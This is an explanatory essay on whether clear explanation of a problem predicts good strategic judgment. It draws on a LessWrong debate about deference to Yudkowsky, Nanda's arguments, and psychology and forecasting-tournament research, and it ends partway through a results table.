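# Whether clear explanation of a problem predicts good judgment about what to do

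## The step from clear explanation to good advice

People who need advice on a complicated problem can rarely test the advice before taking it, but they can judge whether the writer's account of the problem made sense to them. They commonly infer that a writer who explained the danger well probably knows what to do about it. Psychologists, forecasting researchers and management scholars have studied parts of this inference, but no known study has measured both the clarity of people's explanations and the quality of the same people's advice.

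A clear explanation of a problem is one that its intended readers can follow and restate, though it may still be false or leave out something that matters. Strategic judgment is skill at choosing among broad courses of action under uncertainty, such as whether to halt a technology, slow it down or try to lead its development. Readers rely most on clear explanation as a sign of good judgment in fields where results come late or not at all, because they have little other evidence. Risk from advanced AI is such a field, and some of the people who first explained the danger to a wide audience also told that audience which course to take.

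### A disagreement on LessWrong

In November 2025 two writers on AI risk argued about this inference in public. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had posted *The problem of graceful deference* on LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. Benson-Tilsen accepted that everyone has to defer on most questions, but complained that people seldom admit it, which makes one thinker's opinion look like a consensus. He gave his own example: when people asked him, around 2016, why he worked on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), he wishes he had skipped the technical justification and told them it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and wrote many of the essays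 that brought people into the field. In passing, Benson-Tilsen called him the best strategic thinker on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (the risk that AI with broadly human abilities or better destroys humanity or its prospects).

Wei Dai objected to the compliment. He recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that he had opposed the institute's plans since 2004, and he listed several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments that he thought had been visibly wrong at the time. Benson-Tilsen answered that Yudkowsky's essays and papers had supplied "a huge amount of strategic background" and had moved many people to work on the problem because that background was good. He added that he was not arguing from the writings' popularity.

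Dai then suggested that being good at "thinking about / explaining strategic background" is different from being good at strategy itself, meaning picking high-level directions or judging overall approaches. He thought Yudkowsky was good at the first, and that people had mistakenly deferred to him on the second. Dai reasoned that someone can explain the background without having thought of every crucial consideration, and without having good overall judgment once all the considerations are known. The rest of the thread centered on this distinction. Benson-Tilsen replied that skill with the background is "strong evidence of actually being good at strategy."

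Neither of them defended his half of this at length, but a simple case can be made for each. In support of Benson-Tilsen's half, writing good background requires deciding which facts matter, and a strategist has to make the same decision. In support of Dai's, an explainer can stop once the reader sees the problem, but someone choosing a direction must also consider the options, other people's likely reactions and the ways the plan could backfire. One omission at that stage can reverse the answer.

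Another commenter in the thread listed the skills a strategist needs, including coordinating resources, handling information that only one side has, and avoiding risky overcommitment, and judged Yudkowsky a brilliant researcher but not a top-rank strategist. When pressed to name someone better, the commenter conceded that Yudkowsky might be the best at analyzing the risk, as opposed to reducing it, which is the same distinction Dai drew. In a separate exchange about the word "best", a commenter argued that a strategic error is an error even if nobody else would have avoided it, since "reality doesn't grade on a curve". The reply was that "best" is a comparison, so it does depend on how others perform. Both points are right, but readers of advice should care more about the first, because the best strategist in a young field with few strategists may still recommend a bad course.

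The thread ended badly, partly over a misreading, with a ban that Benson-Tilsen soon lifted. Benson-Tilsen never thought people had been right to defer to Yudkowsky as much as they did. In *The Charge of the Hobby Horse*, posted under his forum name (TsviBT, 2025), he summarised his position: Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on the subject, and people had deferred to him too much. Dai said the summary misrepresented his own side of the thread. Zack M. Davis, commenting under the same post, thought the two still really disagreed, because Dai believed people could simply have formed their own judgment, while Benson-Tilsen's remedy was mainly to be open about deferring. Dai doubts that skill at explaining carries over to skill at choosing; Benson-Tilsen believes it does, but doubts that deferring to even the most skilled chooser turns out well.

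*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an earlier forum post, disputed the idea that Yudkowsky's record of beliefs about technology was exceptional.

### Why strategy is hard to learn

Neel Nanda makes a similar argument about research in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. Nanda is known for work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network. He noticed that after his technical talks people asked him big-picture questions, such as whether this research would help make AI safe, and took his answers far too seriously. He calls a good research record weak evidence of good strategic views in his summary, and moderate evidence, "but far from sufficient", in the body of the post.

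Nanda's main reason is that researchers get better feedback in empirical science than in strategy. They can test an idea by experiment and find out fairly soon whether it was wrong. Views about the long-run course of AI rest on extrapolation and analogy, and it can be hard to tell whether they are nonsense. Nanda thinks some researchers do well precisely because their field keeps correcting them. When they turn to strategy, he thinks, they form bad views and never revise them, because they never get enough evidence to change their minds. Strategy also requires knowledge that a technical career does not supply, such as how governments and companies are likely to behave, how much they would pay for safety, and whether the danger comes mostly from misuse, accidents or loss of control. Nanda accepts that groundbreaking research is better evidence than competent research, especially if someone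 has done it more than once. But he says even this shows an ability to pursue ambitious goals, not necessarily to tell which goals will matter.

The argument applies to explanation with little change. A writer who explains something badly finds out within days, from puzzled questions or silence, and can try again. But the writer may wait decades to learn whether their advice was right, and may never learn, because nobody can see how the alternatives would have turned out. Practice therefore improves a writer's explanations much faster than their advice.

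Some readers of Nanda's post disagreed. One, who works on AI policy, agreed about interpretability but thought that fields with slower feedback, such as political science, do train strategic thinking, so how much a research record shows depends on the kind of research. This objection narrows Nanda's claim but doesn't overturn it. Another reader proposed, without giving evidence, that the ability to communicate clearly to a lay audience is itself a good proxy for strategic thinking, which is the plainest form of the inference from clear explanation to good judgment.

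How far a reader should trust a clear explainer's advice also depends on how rare good strategic judgment is, which words like "strong" and "weak" leave out. Suppose, using invented figures, that one writer in ten on some subject has good strategic judgment, and that clear explanation is three times as common among those writers as among the others. Learning that a writer explains clearly then raises the chance that they are a good strategist from 10% to 25%. If clear explanation is ten times as common among the good strategists, which most people would call strong evidence, the chance rises to about 53%. Benson-Tilsen could therefore be right about the strength of the evidence, and a reader who follows a clear explainer could still face nearly even odds of following a poor strategist. Nanda thinks good strategic judgment is rare.

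### The inference in four premises

Set out in full, the reasoning from a clear explanation to advice worth following needs four premises:

1. People who explain a problem clearly understand it.
2. People who understand a problem forecast its course more accurately.
3. People who forecast more accurately choose better among courses of action.
4. The recommendations of people who choose better deserve extra weight.

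All four premises are claims about tendencies, so a single counterexample does not refute any of them. A premise fails if the tendency does not exist or is too weak to help a reader.

In the first premise, understanding a problem means knowing how its parts affect one another well enough to answer new questions about it. The premise would fail if clarity came mostly from something else, such as a gift for prose, long rehearsal, someone else's account, or a habit of leaving out whatever is hard to explain. A good teacher could explain the old astronomy, in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth, clearly enough for any student to restate it, even though it is wrong. To find out whether someone understands a problem, one has to ask them about cases their explanation did not cover.

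The second premise fails for problems whose outcomes depend on chance, timing or decisions that other people have yet to make. Geologists, for example, know a great deal about how faults build up strain and slip, but they cannot say in which year a given fault will produce a large earthquake. The premise would also fail if understanding one mechanism well made people so confident in it that they neglected everything else.

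Dai's objection applies to the third premise. A forecast gives the chance of an event. To choose, a person also needs a list of options, an idea of how each option would change that chance, and a view of what the outcomes are worth. Two city officials may agree that a serious flood has a 5% chance of happening in the next decade, and one may build a wall while the other moves the houses. Their shared forecast does not show which choice is better. If people differ a lot in these other respects, and the differences have little to do with forecasting skill, accurate forecasters will choose hardly better than anyone else.

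People who choose well can still give advice that a particular reader should discount. They may be writing to persuade, want different things from what the reader wants, or know their own circumstances and not the reader's. The reader may also have already taken their arguments into account, in which case giving the author extra weight counts the same evidence twice. Benson-Tilsen worried that when a whole field gives one person's judgment extra weight, everyone makes that person's mistakes together. He believes this led people working on AI risk to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI.

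### Scoring forecasts and comparing people

Testing these premises requires numerical measurement. Forecasting researchers ask people for probabilities, wait for the outcomes, and measure forecasting accuracy, which is how close the probabilities come to what happens over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a government will fall within the year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it survives. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Some studies add the squared gaps for both answers, yes and no, which doubles these figures.

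The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Good calibration alone is not very impressive. If ten of twenty questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% to all twenty is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another forecaster says 90% to ten of the questions, nine of which turn out yes, and 10% to the other ten, one of which turns out yes. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09 and is far more useful for making decisions.

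To compare people, researchers mostly report a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two measures move together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Because lower Brier scores are better, a trait that goes with accuracy has a negative correlation with the Brier score. A correlation does not show what causes what.

Few people have a feel for what an r of 0.2 amounts to. A more intuitive reading starts from pairs. Pick two people at random and ask whether the one who scores higher on the first measure, say clarity, also scores higher on the second, say accuracy. Statisticians have a quantity built on such pairs, Kendall's tau, which *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines as the probability that the two measures put a pair in the same order minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders. If ties never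 occur, those two probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of the same order is (1 + tau)/2. For traits that jointly follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, tau depends on r alone, through a formula from 1909 known as Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as tau = (2/π) arcsin(r). Putting the two together:

chance that the higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

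with the arcsine in radians.

| r | Chance that the higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% |

If two people are picked at random and r is 0.2, the one who explains better has about a 56% chance of also having better judgment, six points above a coin toss. If one explains far better than the other, by two standard deviations (roughly the distance between an average person and someone in the top 2 or 3%), the chance rises to about 61%. These percentages are approximate because they assume normally distributed traits, and real traits are never exactly normal.

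Clarity can be a weak predictor of good choices even when each step between them is moderately strong. Suppose that clarity and understanding correlate at 0.5, understanding and accuracy at 0.5, and accuracy and good choices at 0.5, and that each quality bears only on the next. Under the same normal assumption, the correlations multiply, so clarity and good choices correlate at only 0.125. The clearer of two explainers is then the better chooser about 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the prediction at each single step. If each quality can bear on more than the next, two successive correlations of 0.5 are compatible with any correlation from −0.5 to 1 between the first and third measures, so separate evidence for each step is not enough to show that clarity predicts good choices.

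So Benson-Tilsen could be right even if the middle premises are weak. A common cause, most obviously general intelligence, might make the same people good at explaining problems and at choosing what to do, however good their forecasts are. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* doubted that intelligence has this effect for AI, and described raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk as "somewhat orthogonal", meaning largely unrelated. This is the commenter's impression of the people they happen to see, not a measured correlation.

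## What a clear explanation shows about understanding

The premise that clear explainers understand their subject is hard to test as stated, because readers call a text clear for at least four reasons. The sentences may be easy to read. The account may tell a story in which each event leads to the next. It may include every cause that made a real difference. Or the writer may mark which parts are well established and which are guesses.

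An account of an imaginary flood might read: "Loggers cut down the forest above the town. Bare hillsides hold less rain than wooded ones, so the water ran straight into the river, and in March the river burst its banks." A child could follow this and repeat it. But suppose March also brought the heaviest rain in a century, and the town had narrowed the river channel ten years earlier to make room for a road. The account leaves out both facts and doesn't mention any uncertainty. A reader who trusts it will want to replant the forest and may never think of moving the road.

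Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations always leave something out, using the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of cause. Under this definition, a cause is usually one necessary part of a combination that was enough to produce the result, though another combination could also have produced it. The logging may have flooded the town only together with the rain and the narrow channel, and a burst dam could have flooded it with the forest intact. Since nobody can list every condition, a fairer test of completeness is whether the writer left out anything that would change the reader's decision.

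Readers can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is coherent and its sentences are easy to read. Readability formulas, which researchers have also compared with forecasting skill, measure only sentence difficulty. Readers need to know the subject already to judge whether the explanation is complete. They can see whether the writer admits doubt, but not whether the writer doubts the right things.

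### Why explaining might require understanding

Paul Graham (2025), an essayist and startup investor, defends something close to the premise in *Good Writing*. He thinks writing that sounds good is more likely to be right, meaning that it avoids falsehood, draws the conclusions that matter most, and develops each one far enough. Graham argues that a writer who reworks an awkward passage will never accept a less true version, so any change in the ideas has to be an improvement. He also argues that writers notice mistakes more easily when the sentences flow. He rereads some parts of an essay 50 or 100 times, looking for anything that feels wrong.

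Graham limits the claim to writing that people use to develop ideas. Someone who runs an experiment and then writes it up may describe good work badly, and someone who writes a textbook or popular survey is describing other people's ideas. Much popular explanation of technical dangers also describes other people's ideas, so his argument doesn't cover it.

Graham also thinks a liar can write something beautiful and false by almost believing a false premise and reasoning well from it. For example, if the number of jobs in a country were fixed, immigrants would be taking other people's jobs. He therefore claims only that good-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent, and adds that consistency and truth converge when the writer is honest. That last claim doesn't follow, because someone who sincerely believes the number of jobs is fixed will write the same essay as the liar.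 Rereading can reveal contradictions and missing steps, but it won't expose this error, because nothing else in the essay conflicts with it. Only evidence from outside the essay can correct a false premise. Graham's evidence is his own experience of writing, and writers are badly placed to notice the errors that remain after they revise.

Research on learning also supports the premise. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which explaining a topic often taught people more than other methods, such as reading the material twice. In one study, people who explained why an item might belong to a category were more likely to discover the category's subtle rule than people who carefully described the item. If explaining builds understanding, people who have explained a subject many times should understand it better than they did at the start,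 though they may still understand it less well than a specialist who has never explained it.

### Explanations that listeners can check

The premise is strongest for problems with a demonstrable answer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 215 people a short puzzle online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

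Of the 28 people who answered yes, only 19 gave a correct reason. The other nine were badly confused, often about the premises, rather than just unable to put their understanding into words. On this puzzle, a sound explanation was better evidence of understanding than a right answer.

Trouche and colleagues then showed each person an argument against their answer, taken from another participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those 65 could justify it. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle gave up the right answer. The researchers also tried the same arguments on an altered puzzle, in which "cannot be determined" was the right answer and the arguments were no longer valid. Only one of 26 people abandoned the right answer, so the arguments' logic, rather than their phrasing, had persuaded people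 in the original puzzle.

In another experiment, students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% solved it alone and 63% had the right answer after discussion. All 11 groups in which somebody had started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them the most confident member had started with a wrong one. But 24 of the 55 students who had the right answer after discussion had accepted a correct explanation without learning to use it. Only the other 31 went on to solve two new puzzles of the same type, one of which had a different answer.

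Some of the evidence in the same paper conflicts with this. When ten-year-olds worked on a problem about buying and selling stamps, the right answer prevailed in only eight of the 13 groups where a child had found it. Confident children often persuaded their group, even when they were wrong. Trouche and colleagues also discuss an earlier physics experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse after discussion. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns), which the children had presumably never come across. The arguments for the wrong answer may have been sensible given what they knew.

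In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested much larger discussion groups. A surprising but correct answer spread when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people share an interest in the right answer but disagree about what it is. Someone reading an essay alone has nobody to disagree with. A question such as whether to slow down a technology is also closer to the physics problem than to the puzzle about Linda, since readers may lack the concepts they need and nobody can demonstrate the answer to them.

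### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand things that they cannot explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale of understanding and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after writing than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

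Part of the reason may be that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

This illusion is mostly a reason to distrust people who haven't yet tried to explain, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to distrust explainers. If trying to explain reveals gaps, a person who has written out a full causal explanation has at least faced them. Later experiments weaken this argument. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60 on a 7-point scale, but ratings of the other five also fell, from 3.99 to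 3.45. In a second experiment, some participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings still dropped, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as far as those of people who had explained something. A third experiment, which added topics such as snow, earthquakes and trade with China, showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

The effect is real but small, and some of it comes from people rating themselves twice. Ratings also fell for devices people hadn't been asked to explain, which is a problem for Graham's view. If failing to explain a zipper makes people doubt their understanding of helicopters, they may be losing confidence in general rather than finding the specific part they don't understand.

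A claim about politics that grew out of this research has held up less well. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a policy would work became less extreme in their views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2023. Even if people discover that they can't explain a policy, this does not reliably moderate their views on what should be done.

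### How readers rate other people's explanations

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant brain science makes an explanation more appealing. They described 18 psychological findings and gave each a good explanation, which supplied a reason, or a bad one, which only repeated the finding. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, and the bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

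Weisberg's participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but that the brain science raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and the experts were less satisfied with good explanations that contained brain science.

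Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people and broadly confirmed its result. The brain science raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Participants also barely separated good explanations from bad ones, giving them average ratings of 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3. The bad explanations explained nothing, yet even some experienced academics in neuroscience and related fields gave them two or three points. The pattern was different in the classroom data, which came from 887 students at the University of Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. These students rated versions of the example about knowing facts on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the brain science and only 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored about zero either way. However, the classroom data covered a single example, and the pattern became stable only after about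 400 students had taken part.

The wider evidence favors a small effect. Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis, a pooled study of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild influence on laypeople's ratings. Some related claims have not held up:

- Farah and Hook found little evidence that pictures of brains are unusually persuasive, and noted in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* that Weisberg's study, which people sometimes cite for this, did not test pictures.
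- A 2016 study extended the effect to other sciences, where readers seemed to prefer explanations that mentioned a more basic level of science. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records one attempt to replicate it, which failed. That attempt did not clearly reproduce even the preference for good explanations over bad.

*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* also reports that 322 people in a follow-up study found longer explanations more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite several studies showing that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people prefer explanations with more causes, and even explanations that attach an empty label to the thing they explain. Readers apparently value completeness but judge it by signs that a writer can easily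 add.

Spoken delivery has a similar effect. Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students a short video of a science lecture, delivered either smoothly or haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version rated the lecturer as better prepared and more effective, and thought they had learned more. But they scored only slightly higher when tested, and the difference was not significant, according to Times Higher Education's *Great lecture*. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) noted that a halting lecturer might do more harm in a real course, because students would daydream or skip class.

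Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a longer, 22-minute lecture, delivered in both styles by the same instructor. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) found the same result again in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. The finding is therefore not confined to one video, though these studies used recorded lectures rather than semester-long courses.

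### From readers' mistakes to writers' knowledge

None of these experiments on audiences compared explainers who knew more with explainers who knew less. Weisberg's team wrote both the good and the bad explanations, and Carpenter's instructor knew as much when hesitating as when speaking smoothly. The researchers deliberately held knowledge constant so that any difference in the ratings had to come from something else. They showed that audiences respond to polish and technical decoration, but not whether polished explainers understand more or less than clumsy ones. Outside the laboratory, people who know a subject well probably hesitate less when they talk about it, which would make smooth delivery some evidence of knowledge, even though an actor could fake it.

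In a direct test, many people would explain the same problem, ordinary readers would rate the explanations for clarity, and the explainers would then answer new questions about the problem. The puzzle about Linda comes closest, but the researchers, who knew the answer, judged the reasons themselves, and for correctness rather than clarity.

Readers' mistakes still weaken the inference, because readers can judge an explanation only by their impression of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation's actual quality correlates at 0.5 with the writer's understanding, and that readers' impressions correlate at 0.5 with that quality. If nothing else connects impressions to understanding, whichever of two writers seems clearer would understand more only about 58% of the time.

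The premise that a clear explanation shows understanding is more believable when "clear" means complete than when it means easy to read or coherent as a story. The surest way to check understanding is still to ask a new question, such as whether the river in the flood story would have stayed within its banks if the forest had still been standing.

### Fluent text from language models

Language models can supply easy sentences and a coherent story to anyone, whatever that person knows. Suppose, for illustration, that half the writers on a subject understand it well, and that 80% of them write clearly without help, compared with 20% of the rest. A clear text then raises the chance that its writer understands the subject from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that three quarters of the people in each group who would have written unclearly use a model to make their prose clear. Clear texts then come from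 95% of the writers who understand the subject and 80% of those who don't, so a clear text raises the chance only to 54%. An unclear text would still be equally strong evidence that its writer doesn't understand the subject, but few people would produce one.

The model's explanation may be correct and better than anything the person could have written. In that case, the reader learns about the problem but almost nothing about whether that person's advice is worth following.

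Graham's argument depends on the writer doing the revision. A writer who asks a model for smooth sentences skips the rereading that is supposed to expose mistakes. But a writer who asks a model to criticize a draft, and then fixes it, may find more mistakes than they would alone. Readers cannot tell from the finished text how the writer used the model.

Writers may also overestimate their own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. The essay predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get, but does not measure this. Questioning a writer in person would avoid most of these problems, but few readers of an influential essay can do so.

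## Written reasons and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, hundreds or thousands of people estimate the probability of the same events, such as a government falling by a certain date. Many also write a rationale explaining their estimate. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can compare the quality of the rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts. Tournaments therefore offer the most direct evidence on whether good explanations predict good judgment about the future, though participants don't have to recommend a course of action.

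### How the best and worst forecasters write

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast world events. They kept the 2,284 people who had written at least five usable rationales in English, 55,099 rationales in all. Forecasters on the site choose their own questions, so someone who picks easy ones can get a good Brier score without much skill. To allow for this, Zong and colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. They then ranked the forecasters and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500.

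The top 500 wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per rationale compared with 47. They used less emotional language and more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, and wrote less about the present and future. They also made more statements that a language program classified as uncertain.

The top group's rationales were also harder to read by two readability formulas. Flesch reading ease is based on the length of words and sentences, and the Dale–Chall formula is based on sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones. But the researchers made 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would probably look significant even if the groups were identical. They therefore also applied a stricter threshold, 5% divided by 30, which the Dale–Chall result met but the Flesch result did not.

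One readability formula gives solid evidence that good forecasters write less readable rationales, and the other gives weak evidence. Neither formula measures whether a reader could follow the argument. A rationale about a vote in parliament may score as less readable because the subject requires words like "quorum" and "coalition". Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the inference from explanation to judgment, which treats easy prose as a sign of skill.

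Zong and colleagues also trained programs to tell good forecasters from bad ones using only their text. Guessing would be right half the time. Their best program, built on an early language model called BERT, was right 77% of the time at separating the 200 best forecasters from the 200 worst. With the 1,000 best and the 1,000 worst, which is nearly everyone, it was right 65% of the time. Readers usually face something closer to this harder task, because they seldom choose between the very best and the very worst writers.

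Style alone was less informative. For the top and bottom 500, a simpler program given only length, readability, emotional tone and parts of speech was right 59% of the time. The same kind of program was right 66% of the time when given, instead, how often people expressed uncertainty, quoted sources and referred to the past or future.

The researchers then tested how well a person's first rationale predicts their skill at forecasting. Of the 100 people whose first rationales the BERT program ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62 of the 100 whose first forecasts were most accurate. A single rationale was thus about as informative as the accuracy of a single forecast, mostly because the accuracy of one forecast is such weak evidence of skill.

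### Confidence within and between writers

In the same paper, Zong and colleagues found the opposite result on uncertainty in 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). This time they compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones. The more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

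Both results can be true, because an analyst who sounds surer than usual may have better evidence than usual, while one who sounds sure about everything may be failing to notice when the evidence is weak. The researchers suggested this explanation and checked it by comparing the analysts with one another. Those who expressed more uncertainty tended to have smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.24 between uncertainty and error. But with only 19 analysts, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance, and the researchers did not account for some companies being harder to forecast than others.

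If the explanation is right, readers who know a writer's work well can learn something from a passage that is more confident than usual for that writer, but readers comparing two writers they don't know should not prefer the one who sounds surer.

### Past cases and conflicting evidence

Suppose forecasters in a tournament must estimate the probability that a country's finance minister will leave office within six months. One answers 85% and writes, "The prime minister humiliated her on live television last week, and she never forgives a slight. Her friends are already briefing reporters against him. She'll be gone by spring."

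Another forecaster answers 25% and writes: "Fourteen people have held this job in the past 35 years, an average of two and a half years each, so the chance of a minister leaving in any six months is about 20%. The public quarrel raises that, but the budget is due in March, and ministers rarely leave just before a budget."

Both explanations are clear, and most readers would find the one about the humiliation easier to retell. But if ministers in this position leave one time in four, the forecaster who always answers 85% will average a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.55, and the one who always answers 25% will average 0.19.

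The 25% rationale uses a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often an event occurs. It also has some dialectical complexity, meaning it weighs conflicting considerations. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tested whether accurate forecasters do more of both in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* An earlier version of their paper, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives the figures that follow.

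An existing program rated the texts' dialectical complexity from 1 to 7, using signs such as the word "however". It also rated elaborative complexity, which means piling up reasons for the same conclusion, as writers do with "moreover". The researchers built their own program to detect comparison classes. For each of 100 tournament questions, they chose one rationale with a comparison class and one without, then trained the program on the words that best separated the two groups, such as "year", "past", "average" and "below". The program then estimated the probability that each of the other rationales contained a comparison class. One researcher rated more than 300 further rationales by hand without seeing the program's scores. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.52, which suggests the program was usable but rough.

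Their first study covered 485 people whom a US intelligence research agency had recruited in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers compared each person's average text scores with that person's accuracy. Dialectical complexity correlated with accuracy at 0.20, comparison classes at 0.18, and word count at 0.12. Elaborative complexity correlated at 0.11, so giving more reasons on one side predicted accuracy no better than writing more words.

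Their second study used data from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won an earlier tournament run by the same agency. It covered 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's work in one year). The correlations with accuracy were higher than in the first study, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity, and both were significantly higher than the correlation for length. A correlation of 0.32 means that if one of two people uses comparison classes more, that person is also the more accurate about 60% of the time. The correlation for tentative words such as "maybe" fell from 0.17 in the first study to 0.03 in the second.

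Length complicates these results because a longer text has more room for both past cases and opposing considerations. In the first study, length correlated above 0.70 with both measures. Assuming a correlation of exactly 0.70, a rough calculation suggests that dialectical complexity still correlates with accuracy at about 0.16 among people who write equally long rationales, while length correlates with accuracy at about zero among people whose rationales are equally complex. A long explanation therefore seems to be a good sign only when the writer uses the extra words to weigh opposing considerations.

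In the tournament's fourth year, forecasters could also tick a box to say that they had used a comparison class. These self-reports predicted accuracy less well than the program's analysis of the same year's texts, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.33 respectively.

Karvetski and colleagues point out that a forecaster with real insight into an unusual leader can be more accurate than one who relies on past frequencies from a crude comparison class of dissimilar cases. For example, if a finance minister has already packed up her office, how long her predecessors stayed hardly matters. The researchers still expect the use of past frequencies to improve accuracy across many questions, and a correlation can show only that overall pattern.

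### Judging people on their reasons

Correlations don't show whether better reasons lead to better forecasts or whether skilled people produce both. The Good Judgment Project can help distinguish these explanations because it randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive training in probability or no training. The training covered comparison classes and common errors such as overconfidence.

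In the fourth year, a side experiment with about 2,000 people tested process accountability. One group expected the organizers to judge them on how well their rationales followed the project's guidelines for good reasoning, instead of on accuracy. The guidelines were a ten-item checklist that began with comparison classes. The organizers judged another group on both reasoning and accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues estimated how much each condition added to accuracy and to the length of a rationale. Accuracy is in standard deviations, and higher numbers are better.

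| Condition | Added accuracy | Added words per rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | 0.04 | 21 |
| Training | 0.09 | 16 |
| Working in a team | 0.18 | 9 |

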